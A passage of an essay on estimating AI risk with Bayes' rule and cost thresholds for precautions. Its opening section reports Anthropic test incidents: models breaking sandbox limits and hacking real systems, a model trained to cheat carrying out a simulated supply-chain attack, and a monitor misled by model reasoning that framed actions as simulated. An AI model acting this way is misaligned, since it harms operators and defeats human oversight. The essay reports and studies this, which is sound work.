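In all these tests, people had told the models to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It found no sign that the models in its four incidents hid evidence, worked together or pursued any goal beyond finishing the task. These incidents therefore fit Wiener's warning about badly specified purposes much better than Bostrom's about a system that waits until it can act on its own goals.

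Newer models behaved better in simulated programming tasks that they could not finish without getting past the limits of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get past those limits in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. This supports the view that engineers can fix the problem. But in the simulated hacking tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far these results apply to the real world, and some of the improvement could come from the models recognising tests.

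These rates don't measure how likely an AI agent at a bank is to disobey its operators. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as serious as these four, but in most of those records the model probably had no way to reach the internet and no reason to try. The 80% figure comes from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

An experiment gives better evidence about the cause. If systems learn to break rules because their training rewards cheating, more of that training should make them break rules more often. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat on its tasks, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. This supports the early warnings about rewarding the wrong thing, and suggests that changing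 what training rewards could help.

### What the incidents say about the $100 billion claim

The $100 billion claim has five steps, and the incidents are much better evidence for some than for others.

| Step | Evidence from the 2026 reports |
|---|---|
| Operators give AI systems control over valuable things | Almost none, since the models reached real systems during tests |
| A system acts against its instructions | Strong in simulations with clear limits |
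| The operators fail to stop it in time | Mixed |
| The harm spreads to many organisations | Weak: 15 systems installed the malicious package |
| Losses reach $100 billion | None |

The claim that the forecaster wrote down in advance covers an attack on a real target only if the operators had told the system to stay within the practice network. Anthropic says that none of the instructions in its four incidents specified which systems the exercise included, so the incidents would not count, however alarming they were. The instructions in the later simulations did set limits, and the models often broke them.

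On the third step, Anthropic discovered a January incident in August. One of its monitors, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can stop a system while it is working, caught such behaviour reliably in tests.

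These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a system has to prove reliable before anyone trusts it with something important. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before release and found no sign of misbehaviour this severe. But the incidents support their advice about control. Anthropic believes that properly cutting the tests off from the internet would have prevented all four, and doing so would not have required a better-behaved model.

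The incidents should make a disaster seem more likely, but not by a large factor. If AI is going to cause $100 billion of damage by 2030, smaller incidents would very probably have appeared by now, but they could easily have appeared even if operators keep the damage small.

### Warnings from the people who build AI

Another claimed difference is that AI's makers warn about it, while most makers of other products reassure the public. The companies that sold asbestos and leaded petrol did so, and they had much to lose by raising the alarm.

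Warnings from a technology's own makers have sometimes been wrong. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946) gives the argument. The biologists who paused gene-splicing work in the 1970s could test their fears in sealed laboratories, starting with weakened bacteria. AI has no equivalent of the calculation about the atmosphere, and a test in a sealed environment is less reassuring if the system may recognise it as a test.

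AI companies have commercial reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down. A company that says its product might escape human control is also saying that the product is powerful. It may also want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Thomas Edison warned the public about the dangers of alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse was selling. But customers avoid dangerous products, and publishing an incident can lead to lawsuits and regulation. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that industry leaders' warnings repeat familiar language about superintelligent systems escaping oversight, and that the hype is as extravagant as the panic. The repetition gives little reason to believe the warnings, but the incidents are still real.

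A warning is more credible when giving it is against the speaker's interests. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its own milder account and disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised accepting failure when a task was impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, so the company chose it, a decision it now considers a mistake. A company that only wanted to advertise its power would have had little reason to publish that. But the assessment also supports a policy Anthropic favours, a coordinated slowing of AI development, so outside checks still matter. The company has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently.

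The choice between the two versions also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that market forces will push companies to keep AI under control. They point to driverless cars, where Waymo was careful and succeeded while less careful rivals failed. But crashes are easy to notice, while a chatbot's users may notice that it gives up too often long before they notice that it will break rules.

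AI developers know most about what their own systems did. When they report that a model broke out of a test, they have records that outsiders lack and that an investigator can check. Their advantage is much smaller when they predict what AI will do to the world, because that also depends on governments, criminals and customers. Sinha reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned very publicly in 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Giving up his job suggests that he believes the warning, but it doesn't suggest that he is good at forecasting AI's effects.

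Reassurances from makers should be judged the same way. A company's statement that its monitors catch rule-breaking is useful if outsiders can test the monitors, but a general promise that its systems will be safe is no more useful than Midgley's assurances that leaded petrol was safe.

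## Combining the results into a probability

By this stage a forecaster has a base rate from past cases, reports of how AI systems behave, a record of earlier predictions and some doubts about her own feelings. She can use Bayes' rule to work out how far each piece of evidence should move her estimate from the base rate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If $H$ is the claim and $E$ is the evidence, then

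$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The term on the left is the posterior odds, her odds after taking account of the evidence. The next term is the prior odds, her odds before the evidence, and the last is the likelihood ratio. To turn odds of $o$ back into a probability, she divides $o$ by $1 + o$.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calculates the probability that a randomly chosen American died in 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of that year died during it, so the odds of death were about 1 to 114. Suppose we then learn that the person was at least 75. People of that age made up 57% of those who died but only 5.6% of those who survived, a likelihood ratio of about 10. This raises the odds of death to about 10 to 114, a probability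 of about 8%. The evidence is strong, but survival is still more likely because the prior odds of death were so low.

### Where the earlier results go

The reference class gives the prior odds. Direct evidence, such as how AI agents behave in tests, gives likelihood ratios. The forecasting record does too, since progress that surprised most forecasters may be more probable if a disaster is coming than if it isn't.

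The forecasting record also helps her decide how much weight to give a person's warning, provided she includes the occasions when nothing happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that if people judge forecasters only on extreme events that occurred, even the most skilful will look bad. Someone who predicts a crash every year will seem brilliant after one happens. The paper cites an analysis of a *Wall Street Journal* survey in which economists who predicted extreme outcomes well tended to do worse overall.

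The tests for bias show how far to discount a feeling. Suppose an engineer has felt uneasy about 60% of the faulty systems she has inspected and 20% of the sound ones. Her unease has a likelihood ratio of 3, which makes it useful evidence. But with kinds of system she has never seen before, she feels uneasy about 90% of the faulty ones and 75% of the sound ones, so the ratio drops to 1.2. She should then almost ignore the feeling, but she has no reason to treat it as a sign of safety, because the ratio is still above 1.

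The same check applies to her calm. If, among the systems she uses every day, she feels calm about 90% of the faulty ones and 95% of the sound ones, the ratio is about 0.95, so her calm hardly lowers the probability of a fault.

### The $100 billion example

The forecaster can now apply the rule to the claim about a disobedient AI system. All the figures here are invented to show the method.

She starts from the 9% chance of a software failure this large and lowers it to 5%, because a disobedient AI system would cause only some such failures. Then she lists her evidence.

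| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the disaster is coming | Chance of seeing it if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents have entered real systems during tests and broken set limits in simulations | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| AI's abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Newer models break limits less often, and newer monitors catch more | 35% | 50% | 0.7 |

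If the three pieces of evidence are independent, she can multiply their ratios, which gives 4.2:

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 3 \times 2 \times 0.7 = \frac{4.2}{19} \approx 0.22$$

Odds of 0.22 are a probability of about 18%.

The figures for "if not" are the hardest to estimate, because a future without the disaster could take many forms. Companies might keep agents away from anything valuable, or agents might cause $60 billion of damage, just too little to count as the disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* warns that we usually can't calculate how probable the evidence is under a hypothesis that amounts to "something else happens". She should therefore write down the two or three most likely alternatives and estimate the chance of the evidence under each.

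Suppose she had instead started from feared technologies in general and got a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The same evidence would raise the odds to 4.2 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

She can compare the influence of the prior with that of the evidence by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this as a way to grasp how strong evidence is. The agents' behaviour raises the odds by 1.6 doublings and the surprising progress by 1.0, while the better safeguards lower them by 0.5, for a net increase of 2.1 doublings. Moving from a prior of 1% to one of 5% raises the odds by 2.4 doublings. Her choice of reference class therefore matters more than all three pieces of evidence together, and a forecaster who has studied incident reports for a month but picked a reference class in five minutes should reconsider that choice.

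A real forecast shows the same sensitivity. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence by 2036. He used only the record of similar technologies, the effort that had gone into AI since 1956 and the fact that nobody had yet succeeded, deliberately ignoring how good AI systems had become. Laplace's rule gave 20%, but it assumed a 50% chance of success in the first year of research, which Davidson thought far too high. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 he got 4%, and other plausible choices gave 1% to 18%. The first-year chance, which he took from his reference classes, affected the answer more than any other input. His figures are out of date as forecasts because they still need to be updated on the past five years of progress, but he properly separated the prior from the evidence.

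### How much public alarm is worth

The same arithmetic shows whether fear of a technology is evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose the public becomes alarmed about 90% of dangerous technologies and 80% of safe ones. Alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If one new technology in five is dangerous, alarm raises the probability of danger only from 20% to 22%.

On these figures, a lack of alarm would be stronger evidence than alarm. The public stays calm about 10% of dangerous technologies and 20% of safe ones, a ratio of 0.5, so calm would lower the probability that a technology is dangerous from 20% to 11%.

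A warning that people rarely give about safe technologies is much more informative. Suppose engineers publish records of their own product getting past its safeguards for 30% of dangerous technologies and 2% of safe ones. The ratio of these rates is 15, which raises the probability of danger from 20% to 79%. Most dangerous technologies have no such records, while nearly all of them cause public alarm, but the records are far better evidence because they are so rare for safe technologies. If companies found that such reports attracted investors and began to publish them about 10% of safe products, the ratio would fall to 3.

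Nobody has measured these rates. The nearest evidence is Allan Mazur's finding about news coverage, which suggests a ratio close to 1 for publicity.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company, a newspaper reports it, a Senate committee holds a hearing about it, and an expert who watched the hearing raises her forecast. If the break-in has a likelihood ratio of 3, a forecaster who starts with a prior of 5% should move to 14%. If she also counts the hearing and the expert's new forecast as separate evidence, with a ratio of 3 each, she will get 59%. She can make the same mistake by basing her prior on technologies whose makers warned about them, then counting the warnings from AI's makers as new evidence.

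Even separate pieces of evidence may depend on each other. The correct ratio for two of them is

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H \text{ and } E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H \text{ and } E_1)}$$

so she has to judge the second piece as someone who already knows the first. In the $100 billion example, agents may have broken into more systems because their abilities had grown so fast. Once she knows about the break-ins, the fast growth is less of a surprise, and its ratio might be 1.3 instead of 2. The answer then falls from 18% to 13%. Reassuring evidence can overlap too. If five banks report that their monitors work, and all five bought the same monitor, their reports are worth little more than one.

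Dependence also matters if she estimates the claim's five steps and multiplies them. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that operators fail to stop a system in time and a 40% chance that the harm spreads widely. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 12%. If she doesn't know how they are related, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the limits:

$$\max\{0,\ P(X) + P(Y) - 1\} \le P(X \text{ and } Y) \le \min\{P(X),\ P(Y)\}$$

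Here the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 30%. A system that can evade its operators can probably also spread, so the probability is more likely to be above 12% than below it.

People also correct for one bias and forget its opposite. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons forecasters may overestimate the danger. For example, people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In a footnote they acknowledge that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate it, but they leave those out because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for making laws, but it would give a forecaster too low a figure. She should look for both kinds of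 bias and adjust only for those she has evidence of.

The last error is choosing the prior after seeing the result. A forecaster alarmed by a result of 18% can bring it down to 4% by switching her reference class to feared technologies. A worried forecaster can raise a low result the same way. The switch may correct a real mistake, but the forecaster should record both figures and her reason for the change, and ask whether she would have looked for the mistake if she had liked the first answer.

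### Reporting a range

If the forecaster cannot choose between the two classes, she can report 4% to 18%. *Imprecise Probabilities* suggests thinking of such a range as the views of a committee. Each member starts with a definite prior that fits what is known and applies Bayes' rule to the same evidence. The width of the range then shows how much evidence the forecaster has, which a single figure hides. For example, someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both say 50%, but only the first has much evidence for it.

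Her range should also cover doubts about the evidence. If the three ratios could be as low as 1.5, 1.2 and 0.5, or as high as 5, 3 and 0.9, the probability could be anywhere from 1% to 42%. It would be at either end only if she had erred in the same direction on every judgment, so she might report 4% to 18% as her main range and mention the wider one.

Strong evidence can make the prior much less important. With a combined ratio of 1,000, priors of 1% and 5% would give 91% and 98%. But a forecaster who claims total ignorance, with a range from 0 to 100%, cannot learn from any evidence, because priors of 0 and 100% never change. To learn, she has to leave out priors that nobody has a reason to hold.

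When several classes are plausible for the same claim and she needs one figure, she should average their priors and then apply the evidence. With equal weights, 1% and 5% average to 3%, and the ratio of 4.2 raises that to about 11%. Davidson did something similar when he gave 30% weight to each of three ways of measuring research effort and 10% to the possibility that general intelligence was unachievable, which led to a central estimate of 8%. He set the weights by intuition, so averaging still required judgment. She should not average classes that count different harms, such as extinction and $100 billion of damage, or keep an irrelevant class just to look balanced.

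Someone combining experts' estimates should average their figures for the whole claim, not for each step. Suppose two experts assess a claim with five steps, which both think are independent. One gives each step a chance of one in three, and the other gives each a chance of two in three. Their figures for the whole claim are 0.4% and 13%, which average to 6.8%. Averaging step by step would give each step a chance of one half and the whole claim a chance of 3.1%. That is too low because it ignores that if the more worried expert is right about one step, she is probably right about the others.

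Very small figures need a further check. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. Suppose an engineer calculates a 0.01% chance of the $100 billion disaster, there is a 5% chance that her calculation is flawed, and the risk would be 4% if it were. The overall probability is

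$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.04 \approx 0.002$$

or 0.2%, about twenty times her figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that she made a mistake. The same check lowers very high estimates. If an argument for a 90% chance of disaster is as likely as not to be flawed, and the risk would otherwise be 4%, the overall figure is 47%.

### Is this false precision?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that probabilities of human extinction from AI are "feelings dressed up as numbers". Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Nobody has comparable data or theory for AI. A good forecasting record doesn't help much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. With the Brier score, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show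 that someone without this fault was better. They also argue that a government must be able to justify its policies to the people they burden, and can't do so with somebody's guess.

This is a serious objection to treating a median forecast of extinction as a measurement. It is weaker against the $100 billion claim, since people have records of software failures and can watch smaller AI losses grow. Those records may still mislead. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend in the deaths AI has caused so far would describe present systems, not the future ones people worry about.

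The difficulty remains even if we refuse to give a number. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem of choosing a reference class affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide decisions. He thinks probabilities are always conditional on something. So it is better to say "18%, if large software failures are the right comparison" than just "18%".

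Expressing a probability in words can also do more harm than giving a number. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that it would probably work, and he approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, then test whether precise numbers are worth having. They rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events by 1,832 people to match common expressions of probability, including the seven categories that American intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that precise numbers helped most with very rare events.

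That result supports using numbers for elections and nuclear tests, which have many precedents, but it can't show that anyone can tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 2% chance. Numbers can also be misunderstood. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

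The other main reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. A town that refuses to spend $1 million on a barrier that would prevent a $50 million flood is acting as if the chance of the flood were below 2%. This is correct, but the decision reveals only whether the town acted as if the chance were above or below 2%. If the town's estimate ranges from 1% to 4%, it can't decide whether to build the barrier from the arithmetic alone.

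Ranges can also lead to poor decisions if people consider each choice alone. *Imprecise Probabilities* describes two bets on a coin that might be biased either way. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Someone with no idea of the bias might refuse each bet, but taking both would guarantee her $5. A government that uses ranges should therefore look at related precautions together.

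Uncertainty does not favour inaction either. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay points out that this is also a confident claim about something unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that work across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agrees but adds that the policies should also do good if the risk is high.

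Another comment there is about how a probability depends on what the forecaster assumes people will do. If astronomers were sure to deflect any asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but they would still need to prepare to deflect one. The problem is harder with AI because companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them, so it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean. The forecaster can therefore give two figures for the $100 billion claim, one for if companies and governments carry on as they are and one for if they adopt a particular precaution.

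## Deciding whether the concern justifies action

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on how likely the harm is, how much of it the precaution would prevent, and what the precaution costs. A forecaster who gives the $100 billion disaster an 18% chance thinks it probably won't happen, but a government may still have good reason to spend money on preventing it. Similarly, a doctor may think a patient with a sudden, severe headache has only a 5% chance of bleeding in the brain, but she orders a scan because it is cheap and an untreated bleed can kill.

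### The action threshold

Let $p$ be the probability of a disaster and $L$ the loss it would cause, so that the expected loss is $pL$. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and removes a share $r$ of that expected loss, by making the disaster either less likely or smaller. It then saves $prL$ on average, and is worth its cost when

$$prL > C \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. Suppose a country could make companies fit independent cut-offs to AI systems that control payment networks. This would cost $2 billion and remove 30% of the expected loss from the $100 billion disaster. The threshold is

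$$\frac{2}{0.3 \times 100} \approx 6.7\%$$

The government should require the cut-offs if the probability is 18%, because they would then save $5.4 billion on average, but not if it is 4%, when they would save only $1.2 billion. Two forecasters who said 18% and 60% would both support the cut-offs, so they could stop arguing.

The share $r$ matters as much as the probability, but people argue about it much less. If the cut-offs removed only 10% of the expected loss, the threshold would be 20%, and even the forecaster who said 18% should oppose them. If they removed 60%, the threshold would be 3.3%, and even the forecaster who said 4% should support them. Engineers could estimate $r$ by repeatedly putting a disobedient agent into a sealed copy of the network and counting how often the cut-off stops it.

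Suppose a policymaker thinks 18% and 4% are equally likely to be right. Her average is 11%, so requiring the cut-offs now is worth $3.3 billion minus $2 billion, or $1.3 billion. If she could first learn which figure was right, she would act only in the 18% case, where the gain is $3.4 billion. That case has a 50% chance, so learning first is worth $1.7 billion on average, $400 million more than acting now. She should therefore pay up to $400 million for research that settled the question, provided that waiting for it added no risk, and less for real research, which would leave some doubt.

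### Side effects and permanent harm

Precautions can cause harm or bring additional benefits, and both affect the threshold. If the cut-offs also blocked legitimate payments, at an expected cost of $1 billion, the threshold would rise to 3/30, or 10%. If they instead prevented $1.5 billion of ordinary fraud, it would fall to 0.5/30, or 1.7%, and the government should require them even at 4%.

A side effect can also increase the danger itself. Suppose a strict law drives the riskiest work to companies abroad with weaker safeguards, making disaster more likely. Then $r$ is negative, so the law isn't justified at any probability, and someone who is more worried about disaster has more reason to oppose it.

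Permanent harm lowers the threshold because it makes $L$ larger. If banks could repair all the damage for $20 billion, the threshold for the cut-offs would be 33% instead of 6.7%. A precaution can also have permanent effects, so a policymaker should account for the chance that a company driven abroad will never return.

For human extinction, even a tiny probability can justify action. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A $2 billion precaution that removed 30% of the risk would then be worth its cost at an extinction probability of 1 in 12 million. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both far above that, so it hardly matters for this decision which is right.

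But the same arithmetic would justify almost any expense, and it could equally justify rejecting the precaution. If the chance of extinction is 0.38%, the precaution would lower it by about 0.11 percentage points. If it raised the chance of some other fatal disaster by more than that, perhaps by delaying a defence against an engineered disease, it would do more harm than good. With so much at stake, a policymaker should worry less about the cost and more about whether the precaution lowers the total risk.

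### Precaution and permissionless innovation

When people can't agree on a probability, they often argue about who should have to prove what. The precautionary principle favours acting before the proof is complete. The United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 states a mild form of it, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This form is compatible with an action threshold. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in 1998, goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. Under such a rule, an AI company would have to show that its system was safe before releasing it.

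The rival view is permissionless innovation, which Adam Thierer defended in a 2014 book of that name. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless critics can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use, expressed a similar view in September 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice on AI development: "Run as fast as you can."

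The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because every choice carries risks, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays a drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they notice what a new technology might take from them more readily than what they would lose by not having it.

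Acting on a concern can do more harm than the danger that prompted it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan shut down its reactors, electricity became more expensive and people heated their homes less. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that the reduced heating killed more people than the accident had.

Defenders of precaution have narrowed the principle in reply. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would apply it when people have no reliable probabilities, face some unacceptable outcomes, and care little about the gains they would forgo by taking precautions. Sunstein himself accepts a special rule for catastrophes. The risk of extinction from AI seems to meet Gardiner's first two conditions, but the third is much harder to meet because the gains from AI might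 include cures for most diseases.

Permissionless innovation has the opposite weakness. It works if people notice harm early and can undo it, as they usually can with a faulty music app. Asbestos took decades to make people ill, and by then it was in millions of buildings. Permissionless innovation is more likely to prevent the $100 billion disaster if smaller accidents come first and companies disclose them.

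### The danger of standing still

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it is also unsafe not to build superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because anyone who declines to play that stays alive.

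In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if the chance $x$ of the bad result satisfies

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40 \qquad\text{or}\qquad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

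The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

This model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a cost because about 2.5% of people die each year. If the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at a rate $s$, and the yearly death rates before and after success are $m_0$ and $m_1$, the best time to wait is

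$$t^* = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+s)}{m_0-m_1}$$

When this is negative, people should launch at once. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Each year, research removes this share of the remaining risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

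When research is very slow, waiting achieves too little, so it is better to launch at once. A short wait is better if research is very fast, because the risk is soon small. In the top right cell, people would launch at once despite an even chance of killing everyone, because another year's research would lower the risk by only half a percentage point.

Bostrom's recommended wait gets longer when he allows for people's caution about risk. Few people, for example, would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Giving less weight to the distant future also lengthens the wait, unless life after success would be much better than life today. He expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system is ready, then pausing for some months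 or a few years before using it widely.

He thinks a pause at the wrong time could backfire. If governments paused too early and the pause seemed to achieve nothing, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Development might also move to secret or military projects, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban.

These results rest on large assumptions. Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He acknowledges that very long delays could be best if future generations count too, as he found in earlier work. The models also assume that most of the gain in lifespan would come from superintelligence. If ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing, a much longer delay could make sense. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

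The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, regards such caveats as a way for Bostrom to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He objects that most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves, and that many, including him, care about generations not yet born. Bostrom does consider people's love for their relatives, but only for those already alive, and he thinks the concerns of young and old roughly cancel out. Häggström also complains that Bostrom ignores consent. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence.

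The objection about consent is strong because it follows from Bostrom's own comparison to surgery. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds, and launching the AI could kill everyone, including those who refused. But if a majority votes to wait ten years, some of the minority will die of diseases that a successful launch would have cured.

A policymaker can accept Bostrom's point that delay leads to deaths without accepting his figures. How much that point matters depends on the precaution. Halting AI research would postpone new medicines, but adding cut-offs to payment networks would hardly delay them.

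### Acting while unsure

Some measures are worth taking even if the danger from AI is imaginary. If the cut-offs prevented more than $2 billion of ordinary fraud, they would pay for themselves even with no chance of an AI disaster. Good backups and a proper barrier between test systems and the internet may also be worth having regardless, because they protect against human criminals and mistakes too.

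Making companies pay for the damage they cause is another such measure, since it costs a company little if its systems do no harm. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that obeying a new AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both men think liability is not enough. One reason is that no court can collect $100 billion from a company that doesn't have it.

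Reporting duties impose little burden and help people estimate how likely harm is. If every developer had to report how much its systems were used and each time one got past its limits, forecasters could see whether such incidents were becoming more common relative to use. They now rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic and many safety advocates had so far concentrated on policies that kept options open, such as transparency laws and collecting data on jobs, but that the evidence now justified more. The following month, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to help develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI research. A government could develop these tools before deciding whether to use them.

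A government or company can also commit in advance to act on a stated finding. For example, a bank might promise that if its AI agents break their limits in more than 1% of simulated tests, a human will approve every transfer above $10,000. In a version of Bostrom's model where people can test the system, the best plan is to launch soon if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. An outsider should therefore run the tests, and the bank should not be able to raise the threshold from 1% to 5% after a bad result. Even then, a system that detects a test may pass it and misbehave later.

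An expiry date limits the damage from a law that turns out to be a mistake. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) described a federal proposal that would have overridden state AI laws for only three years. Expiry dates help against status quo bias because lawmakers have to defend a rule to keep it. But temporary measures can become permanent. After Fukushima, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear plants for three months and never reopened them. A law should therefore state what evidence would justify renewing it. For instance, if incidents have stayed rare while AI use has grown tenfold, those who want to keep the rule should have to justify it.

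### How much evidence to demand

Someone who wants to be 95% sure of a danger before acting has chosen an action threshold of 95%. With the loss and effect used to calculate the cut-offs, that threshold would make sense only for a precaution that costs $28.5 billion. For one that costs $2 billion, it would mean ignoring nearly every danger worth guarding against.

Researchers debate this question under the name "evidence-based AI policy." In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue that governments should base AI policy on scientific understanding rather than hype, and that policy should also help produce evidence faster. They recommend encouraging companies to test systems before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who look for faults.

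In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell respond to the wider movement for basing AI policy on evidence. They value evidence, but warn that regulators who demand too much of it will systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. The available evidence is also skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and familiar harms are easier to study than new ones. Casper and his colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals that would help people find and study risks.

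Tobacco, like coffee, is a hand-picked example, and companies also call for more research when a danger is imaginary. The point about skewed evidence is stronger, because nobody was counting the deaths of asbestos workers in 1906, and waiting would not have produced the figures.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because both recommend that governments make companies produce evidence. It is harder to decide on expensive restrictions, such as a ban on training larger systems, when the evidence is still thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls this an evidence dilemma. Governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The report does not recommend particular policies, but it notes that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which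 set out how they plan to manage risks as their systems become more capable, and that most such efforts remain voluntary.

### Anthropic's training delay

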